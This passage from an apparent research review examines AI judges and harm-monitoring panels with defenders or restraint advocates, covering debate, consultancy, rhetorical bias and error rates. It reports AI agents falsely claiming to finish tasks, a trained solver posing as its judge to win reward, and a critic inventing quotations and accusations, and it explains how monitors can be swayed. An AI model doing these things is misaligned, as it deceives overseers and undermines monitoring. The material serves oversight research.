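One likely reason is that judges rely on surface features, which make them too harsh in some tasks and too lenient in others. A dangerous subject makes a refusal look harmful, and tidy code makes a faulty program look sound. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found both kinds of error in judges that checked whether AI agents had completed tasks on a phone. The judges accepted failures when the screen merely resembled the expected one, and rejected successes when the final screen did not show the change.

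Confident language can mislead judges too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges noticed when an AI agent had falsely reported finishing a task. It used AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen failure a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. On one benchmark, no combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65, and judges tended to give honest reports of failure higher failure scores than false reports of success. On a second benchmark, a checklist of what to look for raised GPT-4o's AUROC only from 0.394 to 0.537. These judges did not read an advocate's argument, but their mistakes make the second premise of the argument for leniency more plausible, because a plea for restraint may also sound confident when it is wrong.

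The starting bias may also depend on the question the judge is asked. Judges of programming feedback decide whether a suggestion is valid, and because many different suggestions could be valid, they may approve anything plausible. Safety judges look for harm and may mistake a dangerous subject for it. This would explain why the two kinds of judge err in opposite directions, but none of these experiments tested it by giving the same judge both tasks.

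In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied only the judge's instructions, having Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses with 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. For responses from DeepSeek V3, the share judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even when prompts had the same structure and framing, their results could differ by 20 percentage points. The strictest versions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" or made other small changes in wording.

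Most of the variation came from copyright cases, where the share judged harmful varied by almost 40 points. It varied by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and did not vary for harassment. Wording seems to matter most where people might also disagree about what counts as harm. Zhang had no human labels, so he could not tell which prompt was most accurate, or whether the wording affected how well the judge separated harmful from harmless cases as well as its threshold for calling a case harmful.

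A panel's design can also introduce leniency. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated an action as less risky when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it. Telling a model that it had written the material did not have this effect. In a coding test, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when the model rated its own code in the same turn, and to 0.92 when it rated the code in a later turn. The models became worse at telling good code from bad, which changing the threshold cannot fully fix. A deciding judge should therefore receive the case as material from outside its own turns. The same precaution makes sense for the plea if one model is both advocate and judge, although the paper did not test that arrangement.

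If a judge seems too strict, the operator should check that its false alarms really are false before giving it a restraint role. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with labels that recorded only whether an answer contained one particular planted error. Human reviewers looked at 25 apparent false alarms and found that none were actually false. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, real error. Similarly, a harm monitor's true alarm about fraud could look false if the labels covered only poisoning.

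### Examiner, advocate, challenger and adjudicator

Wahi first tried to correct his lenient judge by rewriting its instructions. Four rounds of changes, including stricter definitions and limits on the scores for known faults, never raised exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Asking the judge to give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, with no change to the criteria.

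He then proposed dividing the judge's work among four roles. An examiner lists the facts without rating them. An advocate argues for the highest score those facts can support, and a challenger argues for a lower one. An adjudicator checks the challenger's claims against the list, weighs the two arguments and gives its reasons before its score.

Unlike the advocate, the challenger can trigger a limit on the robustness score. If it finds a serious memory leak and the adjudicator confirms it, the score can't exceed 2, however well the advocate argues. This counteracts the judge's known leniency, whereas a restraint role without such an opponent would add to it. For a strict judge like the one based on Mistral-7B, an operator could reverse the rule and require that a response be cleared if it contains a confirmed refusal and no harmful instructions.

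Wahi acknowledges that he has not tested the four roles. He also warns that debate can make judges more confident without making them more accurate. The design assumes that the advocate and the challenger will keep arguing their assigned sides.

### A charitable advocate and the facts

In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) tested whether models keep to their assigned roles in TRUST, a system that rates political statements. One model assesses each statement critically, another neutrally and a third charitably. The charitable model looks for a legitimate point in a statement or good intentions behind it, much as a restraint advocate looks for an innocent reading of a conversation.

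Dietrich used 30 English and 30 German statements, including the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run. The advocate received a fact-check of each statement and assessed the statement five times, also scoring how well the facts supported it. Another model, Mistral Large, classified each assessment as charitable, neutral or critical. The table shows how often three models kept their roles on the English statements.

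| Advocate's own score for the facts | Claude Sonnet 4.6, charitable | Mistral Large, charitable | Gemini 2.5 Flash, critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Unclear | 51% | 58% | 0% (two assessments) |
| Contradicted | 0% | 31% | 78% |
| Strongly contradicted | – | – | 100% |

Claude never stayed charitable when it scored a statement as contradicted by the facts, while Gemini stopped criticising statements that it scored as supported. On a panel, an accuser that behaved like Gemini would stop accusing in clearly harmless cases, and an advocate that behaved like Claude would stop defending in clearly harmful ones.

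Overall, Mistral stayed charitable in 67% of the English assessments and 68% of the German ones, compared with 39% and 48% for Claude. On the English statements, about 60% of Claude's failures were critical and the rest were neutral, while only about 30% of Mistral's were critical. In a monitoring panel, an advocate that turned neutral would leave the panel without a defence, and one that turned critical would also add a second accuser.

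When Dietrich replaced Gemini's fact-checks with ones from Perplexity, an AI search service, Claude's figure for the German statements fell from 48% to 33%. Perplexity had found about 2.5 contradictions per statement, compared with Gemini's 1.3. The material an operator supplies with a case could similarly affect how long an advocate keeps defending it.

The pattern is less conclusive than it looks in the table. The advocate scored the facts, so a model biased against a statement might both score it low and criticise it, whatever the fact-check found. Dietrich's original prompt told the advocate that fact-checks took priority over its role, and only 10% of Claude's assessments stayed charitable under that prompt. The revised prompt, used for the charitable advocates in the table, kept this rule but asked the advocate to find a valid core even in contradicted statements. Claude may therefore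 have abandoned the role partly because its instructions allowed it to. A restraint role without this exception might last longer.

Dietrich is the sole author, and a model did all the classifying, including of Mistral's own assessments. Five assessments of one statement also provide less evidence than assessments of five different statements. Finally, a political claim can contradict published facts, but a monitor often has to infer a user's intentions from a few lines of text.

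### Giving in to the group, and arguing without conviction

Models can also drop a role when no evidence contradicts it. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents drafted and debated a constitution, and one of them had an adversarial persona called the Hegemon. In two of the six model families, the Hegemon dropped its role and agreed with the other agents. Even its proposals from before the debate read like those of a cooperative agent. A restraint advocate that did this would be little use against a panel leaning towards an alarm, because it would agree with true and false alarms alike.

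Other models can argue for positions they do not hold. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, then had them debate both sides before an AI judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. But another model, which compared single arguments without knowing the debater's view, rated those against that view as clearer and more relevant.

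If the same holds for harm monitoring, an advocate that privately recognises a poisoner would defend him less persuasively than it defends a crime writer, which would help the panel keep true alarms. But the questions had no correct answers, and the judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever argued for it. The judge may have shared the debaters' views, in which case their conviction did little to persuade it.

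### Whether an unreliable advocate helps

The argument that an assigned advocate makes a panel more lenient starts from the premise that the advocate argues for restraint even in harmful cases. Its instructions require this, but the model may not comply when the evidence is clear, which would weaken the argument. Suppose 70 of 100 harmful conversations are blatant and 30 are unclear. An advocate that defends none of the blatant ones and half of the unclear ones can make the panel miss at most 15 conversations it would otherwise have flagged. An advocate that never gives up could contest all 100.

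If the advocate stops defending users who name a victim, its silence would also be a warning. The judge can use that warning only if it has information about how the advocate behaves, and only if the advocate did not stop merely to agree with the others.

The case against such an advocate is that the panel needs least help with blatant harm. The judge would probably flag those cases anyway, so little is gained when the advocate doesn't contest them. The advocate argues mostly in unclear cases like the pesticide question, where the judge is most likely to be wrong. It also relies on its own reading of the evidence to decide when to give up. If it mistakes a poisoner's subtle request for a novelist's research, it will defend the request as firmly as it would a harmless one.

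How much the advocate can help therefore depends on the judge's starting bias. The judge based on Mistral-7B made its false alarms on responses that people could clearly recognise as refusals. An advocate that holds its position when the evidence supports it would help there, unless the dangerous subject misled it too, which is a particular risk if the advocate and judge use the same model. GPT-4o-mini made almost no false alarms as a judge, so the same advocate could mainly turn hits into misses.

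An operator can test an advocate by running it alone on labelled conversations and having people, or a different model, record whether it argues for restraint. If it did so in 95% of harmless cases and 40% of harmful ones, a plea for restraint would be about 2.4 times as likely in a harmless case. The plea would then give the deciding judge some evidence that the case was harmless, even before the judge read the advocate's reasons. But an ordinary second judge, asked for its honest opinion, might provide the same information without a debate.

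## Whether hearing two advocates leads a judge to the truth

A restraint role can make a panel more accurate only if the deciding judge finds innocent explanations more convincing when they are true. Researchers have tested a version of this premise for several years, hoping that people or weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones by listening to them argue. They usually compare two procedures. In judge-mediated debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers and a separate judge decides. In consultancy, the judge hears only one advocate, who may be defending the wrong answer.

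### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Judge-mediated debate goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed it as a game. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks a winner. The central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because an opponent needs to expose only one flaw in a false story to win.

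"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking two agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to compare every destination, because each agent has raised the point most likely to defeat the other's answer.

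The idea also has a mathematical form. Let H be a judge who can reliably check an argument x for a claim q. With one advocate, the claim succeeds if some argument passes the check:

∃x H(q, x)

With an opponent who can make any reply y, the claim succeeds only if some argument survives every reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Irving and colleagues proved that if two advocates argue perfectly for enough rounds, a judge with limited computing time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory. With one advocate, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

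A lone restraint advocate fits the first formula because it has to find some innocent explanation that the judge will accept. Against a capable opponent, that explanation would have to survive the best objection. But the proof assumes that the judge never errs in the final check, and a harm monitor often can't check what a user intends.

The first experiment avoided this difficulty. A simple program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could argue for the wrong digit, but they couldn't falsify a pixel. Irving and colleagues considered this condition essential, since debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. Monitoring panels often can't see a user's intentions either.

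### Debate and round-table discussion

Many researchers use "debate" for a different procedure, in which several models exchange views, revise their answers and then vote or agree on one. It has no separate judge, and the models work towards agreement instead of trying to win. Results about one procedure are therefore weak evidence about the other.

Discussion can also mislead judges, because the majority tends to prevail whether or not it is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave some AI judges a true belief about a topic and others a false one, then had them discuss it in groups. In groups of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. Groups of different models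 showed the opposite pattern, most clearly with seven members.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* compares discussion with judge-mediated debate when AI models look for errors in other models' work, a task that resembles harm monitoring. In discussions, strong models gave up correct objections to agree with weaker models. In debates, the advocates invented evidence and exaggerated, and the judge missed many more errors.

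One task was to check whether GPT-4 had correctly judged which questions were answerable. The published scores imply that GPT-4o-mini caught 78% of GPT-4's errors when it worked alone, but only 37% when it judged a debate between a copy of itself and Llama 3.1. False alarms also fell by about two thirds, so the debate made the judge much more lenient, whether or not it changed how well the judge could tell GPT-4's errors from its correct judgments.

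The same study explains why competition alone guarantees nothing. Applied to a harm monitor, its model of a rational judge is

log-odds of harm after the debate = log-odds before + l_A + l_B

Here l_A is the logarithm of how many times more likely advocate A's argument would be in a harmful case than in a harmless one, and l_B is the same for advocate B. If an advocate would argue equally well in both kinds of case, its term is zero and the judge should ignore its argument. This can be true of both advocates when they care only about winning. A rational judge would then be no more accurate than without them, and a judge that mistook their arguments for evidence could be less accurate.

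### Clear gains only where the judge lacked information

Debate did well when the advocates knew something the judge didn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read, and the judges chose between two answers. The advocates could quote from a story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly.

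| | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the advocates more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the AI judge more accurate in debates, because the advocate with the right answer benefited more, but less accurate in consultancies. An operator who made a lone restraint advocate more persuasive could likewise make the panel less accurate.

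*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all of them. But on the six tasks where the advocates had no text hidden from the judge, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering the question alone. On the text-only tasks among those six, debate made a judge as strong as the advocates less accurate than it was alone. Most monitoring panels resemble these six tasks, because the judge and the advocates read the same conversation.

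Kenton and colleagues also separately analysed consultancies in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The judge found wrong answers about as convincing as right ones. When the consultant faced an opponent, the judge became much better at noticing wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. This is strong evidence against the premise that a judge can recognise the truth from one advocate's case.

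### A critic who is free to agree

Consultancy can be too easy for debate to beat. In the usual version, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only 50% of the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider this an unfair baseline, because it forces the consultant to defend answers it would never have given.

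The advocates could therefore argue for their own conclusions. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic running on the strong model also assessed the solution and could agree or disagree with it.

Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models tested. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

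One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, accepted a faulty program without making such checks. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to that input but misreported the output as 0. The judge replied, wrongly, that the program had a special rule for zero. Elasky and colleagues had an AI reviewer look for independent checking in a sample of this judge's correct verdicts. It found checking in 67–82% of the verdicts reached without a critic and 16–31% of those reached with one.

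The judges also assessed each solution without hearing any argument, so the published error counts show the effect of hearing only a defence. In the table, rejecting a wrong solution counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm. The figures are approximate.

| Judge | | Solution alone | With its defence | With defence and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | Hits | 64% | 51% | 78% |
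| | False alarms | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5, logic | Hits | 60% | 30% | 53% |
| | False alarms | 35% | 4% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | Hits | 35% | 39% | 67% |
| | False alarms | 6% | 5% | 5% |

On the logic puzzles, adding only a defence removed most of the judge's false alarms but also many of its hits. For Opus 4.5, c rose from about 0.1 to 1.1, a large shift towards leniency. Discrimination (d') also rose, from about 0.6 to 1.2, because the explanations helped the judge recognise correct solutions. A lone advocate can therefore improve discrimination while letting more wrong solutions through. Adding the critic recovered most or all of the lost hits without bringing back the false alarms.

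These rates are based on fewer than 50 wrong solutions for each logic judge. The model defending a solution could show the judge a rule and how it fitted the puzzle's examples. A restraint advocate that reads the same conversation as the judge has no comparable workings to show.

The critic helped mainly through its first assessment. Later rebuttals made almost no difference, and the successful judges became about as accurate as the critic. The judges may therefore have benefited more from a stronger model's honest opinion than from the debate. A restraint advocate cannot supply such an opinion because it must argue a fixed side.

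### Advocates trained to win

Models that are only prompted to act as advocates have not been trained to persuade the judge they argue before. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train models to persuade a particular judge, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

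The experiment had three formats. In the one-turn format, a model called Alice solved a mathematics problem and a weaker judge decided whether her answer was right. In the two-turn format, Bob, another copy of the model, criticised her solution before the judge decided. In the three-turn format, Alice could reply. Bob's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against Alice. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training.

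Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account all four kinds of correct and incorrect verdict. A perfect judge scores 1 and guesswork scores 0. The coefficient fell steadily in the one-turn format but held up much longer with a critic. Alice's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

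The critic, Bob, also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited him to 50 to 150 words. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

A weaker judge was easier to fool. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem. He put these claims in bold and capital letters, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply helped this judge, which did best in the three-turn format and worst in the one-turn format. The extra turn had not helped the standard judge.

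Training turned Bob into the same nitpicking critic whether he was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to attack. Similarly, a prompt asking a restraint advocate to be honest might make little difference if its operator kept revising it to cancel more alarms.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. Bob learned slowly, although another version of Bob could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. That ability was evidently not enough to persuade this judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to sway.

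### Rhetoric in detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway human judges when both sides could answer. Each of 369 people judged one of 68 debates, which were based on four detective stories with known culprits. One AI advocate accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same facts, which they could interpret but not add to.

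In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: anchoring the judge on an early claim, arguing at greater length, using fallacies or writing in jargon. The side accusing the culprit used the device in half of these debates and the other side used it in the rest, so the researchers could separate the effect of the device from the effect of arguing for the truth.

They modelled the chance that a participant chose side A as σ(α + βX), where σ converts log-odds into a probability. X is 1 if side A used a device, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did. The average shift towards the side with the device was then

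Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

This was 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Because of the ½, moving a device from one side to the other would change verdicts by about twice as much. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The researchers selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. They showed each manipulated debate to six models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away. They rewrote the rest. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric on people. But this selection is realistic for an advocate that its operator has tuned against AI judges.

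The 30% of participants who correctly identified which side was using a rhetorical device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. A warning about rhetoric might therefore help a judge, but the experiment did not test one, and the participants who spotted the device may simply have been more careful readers.

People were also right 63% of the time when the advocate with the true answer spoke first and 41% when that advocate spoke second. This difference is harder to interpret because there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, and the two in which the truth came first may have been easier. An operator can avoid the problem by having the judge read each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did.

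Other human judges have benefited from debate even without verified quotations. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 507 people answered questions about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects before and after hearing from AI advocates. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. With only 80 to 90 people in each condition, the difference between the two final figures could also be due to chance, so the improvement within the debate group is better supported than debate's advantage over consultancy.

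AI judges did less well. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, from 84.8% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, though the drop could be chance. Consultancy reduced the same model's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

When the researchers gave Claude a true or false belief beforehand, consultancy, in which it heard a single argument, moved it away from that belief in either case. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges given the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those given the false one. Debate, which presented two opposed arguments, slightly strengthened the judge's existing belief, whether true or false, much like the bolstering that Nemeth observed in people.

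### A restraint advocate without an opponent

A panel that adds a restraint advocate but no equally able advocate for alarm is closer to consultancy than to debate, so the successes of debate don't support it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly describes chatbot use as a consultancy in which a person is the judge who decides whether to accept one model's answer.

Assigned consultancy is an unfair baseline because the consultant must defend its assigned answer even when it may recognise that the answer is wrong. This also makes it a good model of a restraint role, which requires an advocate to defend cases it may recognise as harmful. The main difference is that researchers usually make the consultant wrong half the time, while a restraint advocate is right about most conversations because most are harmless. But a judge who always believed the restraint advocate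 would be no better than a monitor that never flags anything.

Other judges on the panel may argue for an alarm, but this is a real debate only if they can answer the advocate's points rather than vote before reading the plea. The advocates' ability matters too. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI judges of legal cases typically sided with the stronger advocate model 58% to 71% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the figure ranged from 63% to over 90%, depending on the judge. An operator who used a strong model to argue for restraint and a cheaper, weaker one to argue for alarm would give restraint an advantage unrelated to the facts. Even two copies of the same model would not be equally matched if the judge, like Aetheria's, treated unclear cases as safe.

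### When the judge can check the evidence

Debate is more likely to lead a judge to the truth when the judge can check what the advocates say. Khan and colleagues limit their findings to such cases, because an advocate with no verified quotations to answer could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were correct 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This is only a correlation, but it fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that critics helped judges who did their own checking.

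In the pesticide case, the restraint advocate might say that the user mentioned a novel earlier in the conversation, which software could check against the transcript. It might also say that safety documents publish the lethal dose, which a judge with a search tool could confirm. If it said that the user really was a novelist, the judge would usually have no way to find out. An operator could have the advocate label each claim as checkable in the transcript, checkable by search, or uncheckable, and instruct the judge to give no weight to claims it can't check.

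An advocate with access to account records could also tell the judge something new, as the debaters did with the hidden stories. But it might select only the records that favour the user. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment, judges who read the source text did better than judges who learned about it through a debate. The operator should therefore give the records to the judge directly if they are short enough and privacy rules allow it.

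The operator would still need to confirm that the judge checks the advocate's claims against the conversation. One test is to insert a false quotation into some of the advocate's pleas and count how often the judge flags it. Another is to read a sample of verdicts and record whether the judge checked the claims or only repeated them. If it only repeats them, adding an opponent may not help, as with the gpt-oss judge.

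Some cases remain unclear after every check. Even if the user did mention a novel and the dose is public, the pesticide question could come from a poisoner with a prepared cover story. Neither advocate can settle this by arguing better, so the judge has to rely on how common such cover stories are and on its instructions for unclear cases.

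## Error rates of AI harm judges that include a defender

Several research teams have built AI judges in which one agent defends the material under review, and most report that their system beats other judges. These comparisons seldom isolate the defender's effect, because a system with a defender usually also has an accuser, longer instructions and more model calls than its rivals, any of which could explain a better score. Two teams removed only the defender, one in tests on software flaws and the other in tests on criminal verdicts. Two other teams built systems that judge chatbot responses, which is closer to monitoring for harm, but neither tested its system with only the defender removed.

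### What a rising kappa can hide

In Lin and colleagues' Multi-Agent Judge, the defender also gives its own risk rating. They tested the judge on HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 chatbot responses. To build the set, they put 100 harmful goals to 11 chatbot set-ups, either plainly or through one of 11 jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to ignore its safety training). A person scored each response for harm from 1 to 10. If this score and two AI judges' scores spanned more than two points, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the AI scores.

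The system picks five safety concerns that fit the case, and a critic and a defender debate them before a judge. All the agents in the main test ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The judge's agreement with the human labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.571 without debate. It rose to 0.696 with one round, 0.714 with two and 0.733 with three, then fell slightly to 0.726 with four and 0.722 with five.

Lin and colleagues do not report misses and false alarms separately, so nobody can divide this gain between better discrimination and a shifted threshold. The possible shift is large. The 12 ways of asking succeeded 29% of the time on average. If 29% of the responses were harmful, three imaginary judges with the same d' of about 2.3 would get these scores:

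| Imaginary judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 96% | 28% | 0.57 |
| Balanced | 80% | 7% | 0.74 |
| Lenient | 50% | 1% | 0.57 |

A debate could therefore produce the whole gain by making a suspicious judge more lenient or a lenient judge more suspicious, without changing how well the judge distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones.

The version without debate also lacked the critic and cost less than a third as much to run, but extra computing alone probably does not explain the gain. JailJudge, an earlier system in which several agents judge a response and then vote, cost slightly more per response on the same model and reached a kappa of 0.555. Choosing five concerns doesn't explain much of the gain either, since the three-round debate still reached 0.724 without that step. The gain therefore likely came from the exchange between critic and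 defender, but the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

### More policy text, the same defender

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports full counts of hits and false alarms. Its system finds the three passages of written policy that best match a response. An attacker argues that the response breaks the policy or would help someone cause harm. A defender replies by citing exemptions such as research, obstacles a criminal would still face, or places where the same information is freely available. After two rounds, a judge rates the policy breach and the practical danger from 1 to 3 each. The system labels the response unsafe if the ratings total 5 or 6.

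This defender has less freedom than an advocate in a restraint role. It is instructed not to dismiss any concern outright. The judge is also instructed that words such as "hypothetical" and "educational" do not make harmful content safe, which rules out some of the easiest defenses.

Three people labelled 850 responses, mostly to jailbreaks, and by majority vote judged 345 unsafe and 505 safe. The table gives the results for CourtGuard on two base models and for two judges without a defender. The d' and c values are calculated from the published counts.

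| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard, Llama-70B, one policy | 73.0% | 6.1% | 2.16 | 0.46 |
| CourtGuard, Llama-70B, two policies | 87.8% | 5.7% | 2.74 | 0.21 |
| CourtGuard, GPT-OSS-20B, one policy | 89.3% | 9.9% | 2.53 | 0.02 |
| CourtGuard, GPT-OSS-20B, two policies | 95.7% | 11.5% | 2.91 | −0.26 |
| JailJudge, GPT-OSS-20B | 90.7% | 7.3% | 2.78 | 0.06 |
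| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 90.1% | 6.9% | 2.77 | 0.10 |

The one-policy versions appear to include a debate, although the results label them only "ML Commons", after the group whose safety standard they use, which makes them easy to mistake for judges without one. Suleymanov and colleagues list them among their own systems, and the versions' scores on other test sets match those of a version that holds the same two-round debate with one policy document. The full version adds OpenAI's usage policies. Its higher discrimination and lower leniency on both models therefore seem to come from the extra policy text rather than from adding a defender, since the one-policy versions seem to have one too. Another version, which had no policy text, also kept both advocates.

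The two judges without a defender come close to CourtGuard. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy in a single pass, was given the same MLCommons standard as the human annotators. Its d' is 0.14 below the full CourtGuard's on GPT-OSS-20B, a gap that could easily be chance with 850 responses. The clearer difference is that CourtGuard has a lower threshold for flagging. It caught 19 more unsafe responses than GPT-OSS-Safeguard and wrongly flagged 23 more safe ones. A panel with a defender can evidently flag responses readily, at least when it also has an attacker and a judge with strict instructions.

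Some of CourtGuard's apparent false alarms on older test sets may also be correct. In one case, it flagged a chatbot's recommendation of cinnamon and raw egg as a treatment for diabetes, which was labeled safe in the test set. Suleymanov and colleagues found several such cases, but they looked for them among disagreements with their own system, which is a poor way to estimate how common they are.

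### Removing only the defender

In *Let the Trial Begin*, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) removed only the defender from VulTrial, a mock court that looks for security flaws in computer code. In the full system, a "security researcher" lists suspected flaws, and a "code author" acts as the defender, either disputing each flaw or accepting it and proposing a repair. A moderator summarises both sides, and a review board decides. VulTrial labels the code vulnerable only if the board finds at least one flaw that is valid, severe and in need of immediate repair.

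The test used 435 pairs of similar functions, one vulnerable and one harmless. The hit rate, or share of vulnerable functions flagged, was 57.5% with the defender and 78.2% without it. The false-alarm rate, or share of harmless functions flagged, was 47.1% with the defender and 73.6% without it. With the defender, the system judged both functions correctly in 22.07% of pairs, called both vulnerable in 35.40%, and got both wrong in 11.72%. Without the defender, those shares were 14.48%, 63.68% and 9.89%. The hit rate is the sum of the first two shares, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of the last two.

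Jeong and Lee (2026) ran a similar test on criminal cases in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*. An AI judge reads a description of the facts, usually written from the prosecution's point of view. It then decides, in order, whether the act met the definition of the crime, whether it was unjustified (self-defence, for instance, would justify it), and whether the court can hold the defendant responsible. After each provisional answer, a lawyer agent makes the best case it can for the defendant, and the judge reconsiders. An acquittal at any stage ends the case, so the lawyer needs to win only once.

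The two experiments can be compared on the same scale if a conviction counts as an alarm. The second used Qwen-2.5-7B, an older small model, as both judge and lawyer.

| System | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulTrial without defender | 78.2% | 73.6% | 0.15 | −0.70 |
| VulTrial with defender | 57.5% | 47.1% | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| OBJECTION without lawyer | 98.0% | 38.8% | 2.34 | −0.88 |
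| OBJECTION with lawyer | 78.4% | 23.2% | 1.52 | −0.03 |

In both experiments, the defender removed hits as well as false alarms, and the threshold rose substantially. In VulTrial, the defender removed about 115 false alarms and 90 hits.

The effect on discrimination is less consistent. VulTrial's d' was slightly higher with the defender. It got 96 pairs entirely right and 51 entirely wrong, compared with 63 and 43 without the defender. Assuming the two versions' errors were unrelated, a difference this large would arise about 11% of the time if the defender had no effect on discrimination. Widyasari and colleagues focus on the share of pairs that are entirely right, which rose by half. But a judge that calls most code vulnerable can get few pairs entirely right, so raising its threshold for calling code vulnerable would increase this share even if discrimination did not improve.

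In the criminal cases, the lawyer made the judge worse at telling the guilty from the innocent. It cut false convictions by 15.6 percentage points and correct convictions by 19.6. If the judge without a lawyer had used a threshold high enough to convict only 23.2% of the innocent, it would still have convicted about 95% of the guilty, compared with 78% for the judge with a lawyer. This estimate assumes that innocent and guilty cases vary equally, but the innocent cases would have to vary almost three times as much as the guilty ones for the two judges to discriminate equally well. Jeong and Lee write that the lawyer makes verdicts "fairer rather than sharper".

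Courts deliberately accept more false acquittals in exchange for fewer false convictions, because they can correct a false acquittal but cannot undo a false conviction. Most harm monitors, by contrast, can correct a false alarm but cannot undo a harm they miss.

### More and less forceful defenders

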